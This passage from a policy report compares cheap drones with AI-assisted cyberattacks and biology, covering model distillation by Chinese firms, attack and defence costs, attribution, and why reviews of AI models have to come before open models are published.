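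Chinese developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

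Sources disagree about how much training on US AI models has helped Chinese companies narrow the gap. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quotes an American official who considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the companies call it one factor among several. Neither side is neutral, because the US government wants tighter controls and the companies would rather credit their own engineers.

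Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, resembles the American copying of the Shahed because the follower avoids much of the cost of invention. But a drone maker needs only a few examples of the weapon, while a developer needs many answers, and the company selling them can look for suspicious customers. Resellers make those customers harder to find, much as trading companies in Hong Kong hide who is buying drone parts. Training the copy still requires chips, so chip controls and limits on distillation reinforce each other.

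### How far the comparison with drones goes

The drone entries come from earlier sections. The cyberattack prices come from AISI and are for a long automated attempt to attack a simulated network without active defenders.

| | Cheap drones | Cyberattack with AI | Biology with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more attempt | About $450 for a guided FPV drone, tens of thousands of dollars for a Shahed | About $1 to $85 of computing | Almost nothing for advice; materials and laboratory time cost more |
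| Physical bottleneck | Factories, parts, people to launch | Little beyond computers | Practical skill, materials, equipment |
| Chokepoint | Chinese parts, possibly jet engines | Access to the best models, until an open one catches up | Suppliers of synthetic DNA and equipment |
| Attribution | Wreckage often reveals the maker, less often who launched it | No wreckage; many attackers share the same tools | Slow; investigators may first have to rule out a natural outbreak |
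| Cost of defence | About $2,000 to $4 million per shot | One fix works for every user, but each has to install it | Screening is fairly cheap; vaccines and treatments are slow and expensive |

The comparison works best for explaining who gains from a lower price. AI advice on biology is of little use to someone without a laboratory, just as a cheap bomb kit is of little use to someone without an aircraft to carry it.

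A popular hacking tool, like a Shahed drone, is also weak evidence of who used it, because many others have it. Large campaigns leave more evidence, whether they use drones or cyberattacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the political scientist Jon Lindsay's suggestion that, as cyberattacks grow, tracing them may become easier relative to hiding them.

AI hacking is easier to scale up than a drone fleet. An army that wants 100,000 more drones has to buy the motors for them, which takes money and time and leaves records. An attacker who wants 100,000 more hacking attempts needs only more computing. At AISI's lower price, those attempts would cost about $120,000, less than the price of 270 guided FPV drones.

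The comparison with drones fails on defence too, this time in the defender's favour. An interceptor destroys one drone at most, but a software fix stops every later attack that relies on the same flaw, at least for the organisations that install it. Suppose an attack costs $1,000 to develop, and 100,000 organisations each spend $200 on testing and installing the fix. Together they spend $20 million, or 20,000 times as much as the attacker. That ratio would be disastrous for an air defence, but it may be worthwhile for software because the organisations pay once and the attacker has to find another flaw.

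The worst case in biology has no close equivalent among drones. A disease that passes from person to person could spread from one release, while drones would have to succeed thousands of times to do similar harm. A low chance of success is therefore less reassuring for biology than for drones.

Controls on AI models also have to come earlier than controls on drones. A government that starts restricting drone parts late can still reduce next year's output, because every new drone needs new parts. Once a developer has published a model, people can copy and run it with no further supplies except computing power. A review therefore has to happen before publication to be useful, but The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary reviews of new models for cyber risk did not cover open models.
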